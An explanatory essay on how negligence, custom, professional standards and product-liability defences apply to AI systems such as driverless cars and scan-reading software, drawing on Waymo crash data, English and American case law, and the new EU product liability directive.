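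The law professor Ryan Abbott worries that if companies are strictly liable for a machine's accidents but people are liable only for negligence, companies have a reason not to automate, even where automation would prevent injuries. He would therefore apply negligence to a computer that takes over a person's job, and judge what it did rather than how its makers designed it. Once computers become safer than people, he would measure people against a "reasonable computer". Abbott was one of the experts consulted by the drafters of the English Legal Statement, according to the barristers' chambers 5RB.

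On that standard, a radiologist would be negligent if she missed a tumour that a typical AI would have caught, even if none of her colleagues would have seen it. In practice, Abbott's standard for people amounts to a duty to adopt the AI, because she or her hospital could have used it. The standard may still seem harsh, since she could not have seen the tumour by trying harder.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

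Driverless cars provide the best evidence of how such comparisons work, because both crashes and miles are fairly easy to count. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles that the robotaxi company Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and compared each with a human rate calculated from police reports and state mileage figures. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The reduction was 93 per cent for single-vehicle crashes, 92 per cent for those with pedestrians, and 82 per cent for those with cyclists.

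According to Waymo, its human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same cities as its cars, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark upward because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. In Waymo's own figures up to June 2026, which cover 271.3 million miles, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82 per cent. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent.

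Waymo has an interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made a separate comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. The researchers had to use judgement, for example in keeping any crash in which an airbag went off but leaving out those in which someone complained of pain and then walked away. If they had wrongly left out one crash for every one they kept, Waymo's rate would still have been 36 per cent below the human one.

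The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, although 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. The second limit matters less for property damage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an earlier study of third-party insurance claims for damage and injury. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general and 86 per cent fewer than people driving the newest cars, so the choice between those two human benchmarks made little difference.

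These crash rates include crashes regardless of who caused them. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes up to June 2026 were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. Waymo's cars had 48 per cent fewer of these collisions than the benchmark predicts, but the collisions made up a larger share of its crashes because the reduction in other types was even greater. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes this kind of effect. Some of the front-to-rear collisions were probably human drivers running into the back of a Waymo, which the company could not have prevented by taking more care.

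Diamantis's test would also need data that few companies publish. IIHS notes that American companies have to report their self-driving cars' crashes but not their mileage, which only Waymo provides voluntarily. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes by Waymo's former rival Cruise but could not calculate a crash rate. The test would be even harder for hospitals to apply, because a missed tumour may not be discovered for years.

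A court also learns nothing about another company's cars from Waymo's results. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

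### What a good average can hide

The hospital group's AI easily beats the combined average of 9 per cent. Under Diamantis's test the group would therefore owe nothing, even if it never reread the 10,000 scans on which the AI was least confident. Under the Hand formula, not rereading those scans would be negligent.

When the average falls to 4.6 per cent, the group has a reason to reread some scans, but only until it passes. Catching five of the 50 misses would bring its rate down to 4.5 per cent. Rereading more scans could catch another fifteen at a cost far below the harm they cause, but the group would save nothing by doing so, because once it passes it no longer has to pay for the misses that remain. If every hospital stops at the same point, comparing the group with the average will not reveal the omission.

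Diamantis could reply that his test is predictable, and that companies facing stricter rules might never release a system that saves lives. This is a good reason for a court to treat a strong safety record as evidence of care, but a weaker reason to ignore everything else. A court would not excuse a surgeon for leaving a swab inside a patient just because she had the best survival rate in the country.

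An average can also hide harm to one group of patients. In the earlier example, the AI missed 3 per cent of tumours among the majority and 23 per cent among a minority, while radiologists missed 10 per cent in each group. The AI still passes Diamantis's test overall. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, objects to using average accuracy as the standard because it could sacrifice a few patients for the benefit of many.

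One answer is to apply the test to each group separately. If radiologists read 80 per cent of the minority's scans and AI systems like this one read the rest, the combined average for the minority is 12.6 per cent, and the AI fails. But a court cannot keep dividing patients into smaller groups, because chance alone will make a good system look bad in some of them. An AI that misses one tumour in ten has about a 13 per cent chance of missing at least four in a group of 20 ill patients. IIHS had a similar problem with Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate but the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for the city, from 21 million miles, show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes. These figures cover a different kind of crash, so they do not prove the earlier result wrong, but they suggest a court should not have relied on it.

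The hospital may also have to warn affected patients. English doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz argues that if a hospital knows its AI is less accurate for a patient's group, the extra chance of misdiagnosis may be one of those risks. She doubts that the same applies if nobody has tested the AI on that group and there is no known problem. That distinction would give hospitals a reason not to test, unless the law also requires them to.

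### Whether a better average creates a duty to use AI

If AI systems do better than people, a patient may complain that her hospital did not use one. *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) predicted that malpractice law would require machine diagnosis in some fields once it was demonstrably better than diagnosis by doctors. If a hospital continued to rely on doctors alone, both the hospital and the doctors would face negligence claims.

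Froomkin and his co-authors fear that doctors would learn to defer to a more accurate machine, because overruling it would be a serious legal risk. Hospitals would then need fewer specialists and train fewer of them, although developers would still need human diagnoses as training data. If a machine consistently mistook one disease for another and doctors treated patients accordingly, the records would contain few examples of the right diagnosis, and the mistake might go unnoticed. Froomkin and his co-authors therefore want the standard of care to require a doctor to take a meaningful part in each diagnosis. They accept that this would be expensive, because hospitals would have to pay for both the machine and the doctor.

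Berz doubts that the law will impose the duty. She made the case briefly in *From Optional to Obligatory*, a 2024 article on Oxford Law Blogs, and at length in 2026. One of her reasons is that doctors cannot easily tell whether a system's published accuracy will hold for their own patients. She cites research in which machine-learning models for hospitals missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Another is that an AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued. Adoption also takes effort, and the National Health Service lists 29 compliance steps for it, 20 of them required by law.

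Her point about individual doctors is a good defence for an outstanding radiologist who misses only 4 per cent of tumours, since she would do worse by deferring to an AI that misses 5 per cent. But it is a poor defence for a hospital group, which chooses for its whole staff and can test a system on its own past scans before buying it. If the tests show that the AI would reduce the group's misses from 100 a year to 50, it would prevent harm worth 2,000,000. A group that refused to buy it for much less than that would need some other reason, such as worse results for a minority.

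Berz supports her argument with English cases in which judges hesitated to infer from statistics alone what had caused a particular person's illness. In a 2002 case about contraceptive pills, for example, the court considered whether the pills had doubled the risk of cardiovascular injury. A patient with a missed tumour may have better evidence. If the hospital has kept her scan and can still run the version of the AI available at the time, an expert can check whether it flags the tumour.

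Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use an AI only if regulators have approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information about its testing and limits. A doctor who then does not use it must explain why. She might say that the patient refused or that the case was outside the system's intended use, but general unease would not be enough. Berz also argues that a doctor has to follow a particular recommendation only if she can understand in clinical terms why the system made it.

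This last condition may be too strict. An explanation can help a doctor notice that the AI has relied on something irrelevant. But if careful tests show that patients do better when doctors follow a system's unexplained recommendations, ignoring those recommendations because they are unexplained will hurt some patients.

According to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*, the English Legal Statement accepts that professionals may sometimes have a duty to use AI. The court would ask whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" should have used AI, according to a passage quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*. The answer would depend on guidance from professional bodies and expert evidence of what competent professionals do. Clyde & Co expect courts to keep deferring to responsible medical opinion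 even where an AI is more accurate than the clinician at a specific task.

The Statement is therefore closer to Berz than to Froomkin and his co-authors. A lower error rate creates no duty by itself, but it may persuade the profession to recommend the system. What Froomkin and his co-authors predicted would then happen, but more slowly. Waiting for that recommendation protects patients from systems that do well only in tests. But if the system really is as good as its tests suggest, a hospital group that waits three years will miss 150 more tumours than it would have with the AI.

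## The view that industry or professional practice sets the standard

Suppose a patient proves that the hospital group could cheaply have reread the 10,000 scans on which its AI was least confident, and the group replies that no other hospital does so. The group is appealing to custom, meaning what firms or professionals in a field ordinarily do. In most negligence cases, this argument helps the defendant but does not decide the case. It may win the case if the decision not to reread the scans was one of professional judgement.

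### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 two coal barges sank in a storm off the US Atlantic coast. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their masters had not heard the weather reports that warned of the storm. The tugs' owners argued that tug owners did not generally supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion, found the owners negligent.

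*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) treats *The T.J. Hooper* as the usual starting point for how tort law regards industry standards. In that case, Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must have the last word. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

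Hand went further than the case needed, because some tugs did carry radios. A patient who can name one hospital that rereads its low-confidence scans is in the same position as the barge owners. If she can name none, she has to rely on Hand's broader statement and will need strong figures on cost and benefit to persuade a court that every hospital is careless.

Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, complying with custom is evidence that a person was not negligent, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence that she was. In either case, a jury may still find the opposite.

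The words about increasing risk protect early adopters. If radiologists read every scan at other hospitals, the group departs from custom by giving the work to an AI. The AI halves the group's misses, so the departure alone is not evidence of carelessness. But the minority patients in the earlier example do worse with the AI than with radiologists, so they could cite the departure as evidence that the group was careless.

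### When a profession sets its own standard

Courts defer much more to doctors. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a relaxant drug. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that the House of Lords later required, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, that the professional opinion withstand logical analysis.

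American courts apply a similar rule, which *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) calls the customary care standard. Jurors may ask whether a doctor departed from the customs of the profession, but not whether those customs are reasonable. A doctor may follow a school of thought that most colleagues reject. The patient usually needs an expert witness to prove what the custom is, and in many states cannot sue unless a member of the profession certifies that the claim has merit. Choi stresses that this standard is not inherently higher or lower than ordinary care, since a profession may expect more or less of its members than a jury would.

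The best-known American decision to override a medical custom is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her eye doctors diagnosed when she was 32. They had not measured her eye pressure earlier because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, of whom only about 1 in 25,000 had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington relied on *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

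The court did not calculate the cost of testing everyone. If each test had cost 20, as a rereading does in the hospital example, finding one case would have cost 500,000, not counting further examinations for healthy patients who tested positive. The targeted rereading finds a missed tumour for 10,000. A court could therefore think *Helling* was wrongly decided and still find the hospital group negligent.

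Few courts have followed *Helling*, although deference to doctors may be weakening in other ways. Choi cites the law professor Philip Peters, who argued in 2000 that American malpractice law was gradually moving from custom towards ordinary reasonable care.

The choice of rule matters most when hospitals customarily take a precaution but don't take it far enough. Suppose they ordinarily reread the 5,000 scans with the lowest confidence scores, and the group does the same, spending 100,000 and catching 12 misses. Rereading the next 5,000 would cost another 100,000 and catch eight more, preventing harm worth 320,000.

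Under the Hand formula the group is negligent. Under section 13, its compliance with custom counts in its favour, but a jury could still find against it. Under *Bolam* it would probably win, unless the eight patients could persuade the judge that stopping at 5,000 makes no sense. Expert witnesses might reply that radiologists are scarce and that the extra hours would delay urgent scans, and a judge who believed them would have to call the practice logical. The group would then owe the eight patients nothing and have no financial reason to spend the second 100,000.

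The patients could also argue that *Bolam* does not apply. A radiologist uses medical judgement to decide whether a shadow is a tumour, but managers decide how many scans the hospital pays her to reread, and that is partly a budget decision based on a table of costs and results. Judges defer to doctors because they cannot settle medical disagreements themselves, which is a weaker reason to defer to managers' calculations.

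### Why courts defer

The best argument for deferring to professional custom begins with errors that nobody could avoid at a reasonable cost. Even if the hospital group rereads 10,000 scans, it will still miss 30 tumours a year, and each of those patients can sue. Choi points out that doctors inevitably lose some patients and lawyers some cases, yet jurors easily blame them afterwards. Thirty juries might each think of a different extra precaution, and no hospital could have taken them all. If professional custom sets the standard, all thirty juries apply the same one. Choi worries that the public would otherwise lose faith in services it cannot do without.

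Custom also gives fair notice. The group must decide in January how many scans to reread. It can find out what other hospitals do, but not how a jury will value a missed tumour, and under the Hand formula that value determines how many scans the group must reread. A hospital that followed the best guidance available may reasonably complain if a court invents a different rule afterwards.

The third consideration is expertise, since a juror needs radiologists to explain whether a competent radiologist would have seen a faint tumour. Hurwitz and Lu attribute much of custom's value to collective learning, because a practice that has survived many accidents probably reflects lessons from them. They add that customs around a new technology reflect little such learning. When hospitals have used a program for only a year, their common practice may simply be to keep the supplier's default settings.

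The case for deferring to the profession is also weaker when a precaution's benefit can be measured. A court has to trust the profession when nobody can say how much good a precaution does. Once a hospital has counted its AI's errors and knows how many of them a second reader would catch, a judge can follow most of the argument without medical training. Expert evidence would still matter for drawbacks the count doesn't cover, such as delays to other patients.

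### The English Taskforce on professionals who use AI

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the professional standard as its starting point in its Legal Statement of July 2026. It consulted on a draft in January and February (5RB), and its position changed little between the two versions, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The Legal Statement defines AI by its autonomy, which Whittaker summarises as meaning that outputs do not follow predictably from inputs, the reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the result.

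The Taskforce concluded that professionals owe the same reasonable skill and care when they use AI as in the rest of their work, so courts will compare them with competent colleagues. The Legal Statement, as quoted by Legal Futures, holds that a professional must ensure "sufficient testing of the AI system" for the task and be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the system works. A professional who "fails to exercise oversight" of its outputs is likely to be negligent, and oversight may include identifying and dealing with errors and biases.

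A hospital that uses a program with a known error rate must do more than measure the errors. Clyde & Co think that a professional who does not understand a tool well enough will struggle to show that she used it with reasonable skill, as would a radiologist who never asked how often the program misses tumours. A radiologist who did ask, but then treated every output alike, may also fall short of the standard by failing to deal with the errors she knew about.

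Clyde & Co also advise clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. These notes would help a court decide whether a doctor exercised judgement, and would show if the doctor had accepted every answer for the same stock reason.

One of the Taskforce's examples fits awkwardly with a test based on practice. Browne Jacobson describe it as a radiologist failing to use an AI system that is extremely effective at identifying tumours and reasonably priced. The example depends on effectiveness and cost, which are considerations from the Hand formula, and not on how many other radiologists use the system. Clyde & Co reconcile it with the practice-based test through *Bolitho*, arguing that a refusal to use the system might not withstand logical analysis. If courts accept that reading, a profession's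 customs will give it little protection when it ignores a cheap and effective tool, and English law will be closer to *The T.J. Hooper* than *Bolam* suggests.

The Taskforce also says that reasonable skill changes as tools become common. Courts can speed this up, as Hurwitz and Lu show in their account of the early history of X-rays. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated X-rays in 1895, and many doctors at first regarded them as a toy. American judges began admitting X-ray images as evidence in 1897, and surgeons were soon reading advice to X-ray every difficult case, even if mainly for their own protection. Lawsuits helped make X-rays standard practice, and later courts could hold doctors to that practice. Hospitals may come to use AI for the same defensive reason, so a court should be careful about treating its spread as proof that it works.

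### Whether developers belong to a profession

Radiologists plainly belong to a profession. The people who build their software may not, and Choi considers which standard should apply to them. He would reserve the customary care standard for work that meets three conditions:

- Practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is uncertain.
- Serious harm sometimes follows even from competent work.
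- Society depends on the service in spite of that harm.

AI development clearly meets the second condition, because a model only approximates the world and will sometimes be wrong. Whether it meets the first is less clear. Developers choose a learning method, its settings and the training data, often by trial and error, but they mostly reuse choices that have worked before, and the training process then produces the model automatically. Choi also thinks that testing gives more objective evidence of care for AI than for ordinary software, because a model's errors are easier to count, though he warns that models often do worse in use than in tests. A known error rate is therefore a reason to judge developers by ordinary care, since a court has less need to defer when it can check the results.

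On the third condition, Choi thought in 2024 that society did not yet depend on AI. He compared AI to aviation in 1938, when the American Law Institute classed flying as ultrahazardous. Pilots could not control aircraft as reliably as drivers controlled cars, crashes did serious harm, and few people needed to fly. Courts imposed strict liability on ultrahazardous activities, and Choi would impose it on AI at first. As society came to rely on AI, he would apply the professional standard to work where experts still disagreed and ordinary reasonable care to work where they had agreed on a baseline.

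Part of this argument is out of date. Whittaker wrote in July 2026 that organisations in virtually every sector of the economy were deploying AI at scale. Widespread use does not prove that a service is essential, but it makes the comparison with early aviation much weaker. For scan reading, a better measure of dependence is how many more tumours a hospital would miss without its AI. The hospital group would miss twice as many, so on Choi's own reasoning strict liability should no longer apply to its system, though it might still apply to a novelty chatbot.

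Law professors have noticed that the professional standard could make developers' ethical codes enforceable. A review of Choi's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that the professional standard would strengthen those inside the industry who push for better design, whereas an ordinary care standard might expose developers to far greater liability. But a court applying the customary care standard would have no reason to enforce an ethical principle that most developers ignore, because that principle would not be a custom.

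Hurwitz and Lu reply that there is no AI profession for courts to defer to. Doctors need a licence, and a careless doctor may face a regulator as well as a lawsuit, but AI engineers have no equivalent licence or regulator. Courts may therefore be less willing to presume that AI companies act reasonably, and more willing to suspect a young industry of lagging behind, as Hand suspected the tug owners.

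Choi answers the point about licences by arguing that courts developed the malpractice rules when medicine and law had little prestige and were full of infighting, so formal organisation cannot be what justifies deference. He is less comfortable with the fact that many leading AI researchers have warned that their field is dangerous and needs outside control. He asks whether courts should trust an occupation to govern itself when its leaders doubt that it can.

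It can also be unclear which of the two groups someone belongs to. In *Kennedy v. Medtronic* (2006), an Illinois case, a specialist from the device maker attended a patient's operation and checked the wires. Hurwitz and Lu explain why it was hard to choose a standard of care for her. She was not a doctor, so a medical standard seemed wrong, but such specialists attend operations because they know their devices better than the surgeons do. A supplier's engineer who sets the confidence threshold at the hospital group would raise the same problem, because he is not a radiologist but his choice determines which patients get a second reading.

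### How published standards reach the courtroom

Developers can point to published standards instead of unwritten custom. The best known for AI in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. International bodies have issued ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets it.

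To study how courts treat industry standards, Hurwitz and Lu collected 107 reported American cases, mostly about physical products. They found that complying with a standard almost never wins a case outright, and that violating one rarely loses it without further evidence. The sample is too small for statistical analysis and leaves out unreported decisions. They also used ChatGPT to write the first draft of their analysis, then revised it. But their main finding agrees with *The T.J. Hooper* and section 13, so it does not depend on the sample alone.

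Most of the arguments in these cases were about whether the jury should see the standard. Judges considered whom it addressed, and some refused to apply workplace safety rules to manufacturers because the rules bind employers. Judges also considered when the standard was published. In a 2002 Mississippi case, the court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. But in 2008 a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible.

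Relying on an industry standard can do little to protect a company from liability. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla wanted to rely on an engineering standard that classifies automated driving by levels. At the level Tesla claimed for its system, the driver must supervise the car at all times. The judge let the jury hear about the standard, but in August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

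AI frameworks may help defendants even less, because they mostly describe procedures. NIST's framework is voluntary, and Choi quotes NIST's description of it as neither "a checklist" nor "an ordered set of steps". Neither it nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a limit on how many tumours a hospital's program may miss. The group could identify its risks, test its AI, document every decision and still leave the 10,000 least confident scans unread. Its records would then help the patients by showing that the group knew where the errors were and what it would have cost to catch them.

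Recent American laws will produce more records of this kind. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Both laws concern disasters rather than missed tumours, so neither gives the hospital group a standard to follow. They could still matter in a lawsuit against a developer, because Hurwitz and Lu note that courts may treat a departure from a company's own safety practice as evidence of negligence when it increases risk, and a published plan is easy to compare with what the company did.

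The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. Claimants might use it to show what precautions the companies themselves considered feasible. They would find it harder to argue that signing created a new duty to the public. According to Hurwitz and Lu, when a claimant bases a claim on a voluntary promise, courts usually want proof that somebody relied on the promise or that the defendant's conduct increased the risk.

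### Statutes that make compliance a defence

Legislation usually sets a minimum standard of care. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself establish a breach of duty, if the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant from that kind of harm. Obeying the statute does not prove that the defendant took enough care. Developers who hope that regulation will protect them from lawsuits therefore need the legislation to include a clause granting that protection.

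Some older statutes protect manufacturers that comply with government standards. Michigan presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standard, but the claimant may rebut this. Texas has a similar presumption for vehicles, and its Supreme Court confirmed in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) that a claimant can overcome it by showing that the federal standard did not adequately protect the public. Michigan once gave drug companies much stronger protection. With a few exceptions, they were not liable for drugs that had federal approval, but the state repealed that protection in 2023.

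Federal law can also displace state negligence claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred certain claims about medical devices that had passed the Food and Drug Administration's full premarket approval process. The Court had refused in an earlier case to give such broad protection to devices that reached the market by a less demanding route. Whether the maker of a scan-reading program is protected from such claims might therefore depend on how the agency reviewed the program. The hospital group could not use this defence for its own decision to skip a second reading, because the agency approves devices, not hospital staffing.

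Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act also creates a presumption that a high-risk system meeting officially recognised standards satisfies the Act's corresponding requirements. Hurwitz and Lu point out, however, that this presumption concerns regulators. Whether it helps a company sued by an injured person depends on the tort law of each member state.

A lawmaker who wants more certainty for AI companies could copy any of these models. The Texan model has the advantage of letting claimants challenge a weak standard. A conclusive defence like Michigan's old rule for medicines would be safe only if the standard were demanding and somebody kept it up to date, which is difficult when developers change their systems every few months.

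### When one company writes the standard

Deferring to industry practice assumes that the practice reflects more than the defendant's own preferences. In a concentrated industry, a dominant company may in effect set the standard by which courts will judge it. Hurwitz and Lu ask what industry practice can mean when a few firms set it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 defamation case, a Georgia court counted it in OpenAI's favour that the company had led the industry in efforts to reduce errors, but a company can do more than its competitors and still do too little.

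Formal standards can have the same weakness. In a 2003 Wisconsin case, the court described concerns that the committee responsible for a voluntary safety standard had not represented a broad range of interests.

The hospital group could run into this problem without noticing. Suppose one supplier sells scan-reading programs to nearly every hospital and recommends in its manual that they reread only the 2,000 scans with the lowest confidence scores. Rereading fewer scans makes the program look cheaper to run. Within a few years almost every hospital would follow the manual, and an expert witness could truthfully testify that this was accepted practice. Under section 13, a jury could look at the supplier's reasons and find the practice careless. An English judge applying *Bolam* would first have to decide whether hospitals that had all followed the same manual amounted to a responsible body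 of opinion.

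## The defence that nothing better was possible

When a scan-reading program misses a tumour, its developer may argue in court that the program was "state of the art". Lawyers use this phrase for three different claims. The developer may mean that its competitors were selling similar programs, which is an appeal to custom and counts only as evidence of care. It may mean that nobody knew how to build a program that missed fewer tumours. Or it may mean that nobody could have known the program would miss tumours like this one.

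A defendant needs separate proof that its program matched what others sold, that no better program was possible, and that the danger was unknowable. Competitors' brochures show what everyone was selling, but not that a better program was impossible, because the whole industry may have neglected the same improvement. A danger can also be known before there is a remedy. For example, doctors knew that some cancer drugs caused hair loss long before they could do anything about it.

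A deployer that has measured how often its system makes a certain kind of error cannot claim that the danger from such errors was unknowable. It can still argue that other deployers did the same, or that nothing safer was available. A case involving an unfamiliar kind of error is harder, because a court must decide how specific the deployer's knowledge had to be. Judges have faced similar questions about asbestos, an antibiotic and donated blood.

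### Dangers nobody could have known

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers who had fallen ill from asbestos sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to consider this defence, because strict liability depends on how dangerous the product was rather than on how its maker behaved. The court added that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that a trial about what scientists might have discovered decades earlier would be long and confusing. It also hoped to encourage safety research. That reason is odd if no research could have revealed the danger, but makes more sense if courts cannot reliably tell an undiscoverable danger from one nobody tried to discover.

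Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. A doctor had given his infant daughter an antibiotic that turned her teeth grey, and the manufacturer said it could not have known of this side effect when she first took the drug. The court held that manufacturers need to warn only of dangers they knew or should have known about from the information reasonably available. But it made the manufacturer prove that the information was not available, and it recognised that a manufacturer may have to warn of dangers it learns about after the sale.

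European lawmakers had the same argument over their 1985 directive on defective products, as Mr Justice Burton recounted in the English High Court in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The European Commission's first draft would have made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Critics warned that insuring against unknown dangers would be expensive and might discourage innovation. The final text therefore contains a development-risk defence. Under Article 7(e), a producer escapes liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not enough for anyone to discover the defect.

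The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge in the world, not on what an average company knows. In a 1997 case about how Britain had copied the defence into its own law, an adviser to the European Court of Justice wrote that industry practices and safety standards were irrelevant. A developer therefore cannot use the defence just by proving that no competitor tested for the problem. The adviser made an exception for research that producers had no realistic chance of seeing, such as a Chinese-language paper that never left Manchuria.

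Burton thought a better example of inaccessible knowledge might be unpublished research inside one company's laboratory. That exception could matter for AI, since developers keep many of their test results private. A competitor's secret results would not defeat the defence, but a developer's own results would, because the developer can hardly prove that a defect was undiscoverable if its staff had discovered it.

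### The infected blood

The claimants in *A v National Blood Authority* were 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions after 1 March 1988. Specialists had known since at least the 1970s that an unidentified agent in some donated blood caused hepatitis, and they thought between 1 and 3 per cent of British blood carried it, but at first nobody had a test that could identify infected bags. An American company announced in May 1988 that it had identified the virus. Another published details of a test in 1989, and blood centres throughout England and Wales introduced testing in September 1991.

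The claimants relied on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the directive into British law, and did not allege negligence. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case*, a law firm's summary, calls the result the first major UK decision on strict liability. The judge had to decide whether the blood was defective and, if so, whether the development-risk defence applied.

A product is defective under the 1985 directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking all circumstances into account. The blood authorities argued that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible. They had a duty to supply blood, and in their view patients could expect them only to take the precautions reasonably available.

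Burton disagreed, reasoning that the directive was meant to spare injured people from having to prove what the producer should have done, and that asking whether the producer could have avoided the defect would bring that burden back. He also noted that the directive's drafters had not adopted a proposal, modelled on American law, for special wording on "unavoidably unsafe but useful products". After an Illinois court held a hospital strictly liable for infected blood in 1970, American legislatures passed statutes to protect blood suppliers.

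Burton called the infected bags "non-standard" because they differed from what the authorities meant to supply. The authorities replied that all the bags were alike, since each carried the same risk. He found this too philosophical, because 99 bags in 100 would do no harm and the patient had received the infected one. He did not accept that patients had agreed to "a form of Russian roulette", and he held that doctors' knowledge of the risk did not lower the safety patients could expect, since the public had not been told.

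The development-risk defence depended on what it means to discover a defect. The authorities argued that a defect was discoverable only if they could find it in the particular bag. The claimants argued that it was enough to know that some blood was infected. Burton agreed with the claimants. A producer that knows some of its products are dangerous, and supplies them because it cannot tell which, does so at its own risk. The defence can protect a producer from liability for a problem that nobody yet knows about, but not once accessible research has revealed it.

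Burton also considered what would follow if he was wrong about the law. Before the hepatitis C test existed, some countries screened donors with indirect tests, such as one for a liver enzyme often raised in people with hepatitis. According to a summary by the UK's Infected Blood Inquiry, he thought a measure that reduces risk should be taken unless its disadvantages outweigh its advantages, a standard close to the Hand formula. By that standard, he would have found the blood defective from March 1988 anyway, and the infection discoverable in individual donations from March 1990.

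Later judges have rejected part of his reasoning. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), both about artificial hips, the High Court held that how easily a producer could have avoided a risk may affect the safety people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer, DePuy, won both cases because its hips were not defective, so the court did not decide either case on the development-risk defence.

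### Software that its developer can still change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. Under the new directive, software is a product and whoever develops it is a manufacturer. A hospital that only uses a program is not a manufacturer, but it may become one if it builds a program for its own use, or if it substantially modifies a bought program without the supplier's consent and then puts it into service.

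The development-risk defence survives, but the relevant period is longer. Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge at the time of release counted. The new wording also refers to the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases a program in January, researchers discover in June that it misreads images from one make of scanner, and in September the program misses a patient's tumour on such an image. The developer could rely on what people knew in January under the old rule, but probably not under the new one if it could have sent out an update before September.

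The word "probably" is needed because the directive joins the two periods with "or", so a developer might argue that it can choose the earlier one. Courts are unlikely to accept that reading because it would make the added words pointless.

Under a separate rule, manufacturers can normally escape liability for defects that arise after release. But Article 11(2) of the 2024 directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within their control, including a faulty update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that leaves a known fault uncorrected therefore cannot defend itself by proving that the program was safe when sold.

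Member states may abolish the development-risk defence, as Luxembourg and Finland did under the 1985 directive. A state that wants to keep an existing rule removing the defence must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new rule must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate, and the state must wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion before introducing it. A new rule could perhaps remove the defence for diagnostic software, but not for all products.

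Each member state must bring laws implementing the directive into force by 9 December 2026. A directive does not by itself entitle a patient to sue a private company, so her lawyer has to check whether her country has passed its law and whether that law includes the defence. If the country misses the deadline, its courts must still interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

### Fabricated answers

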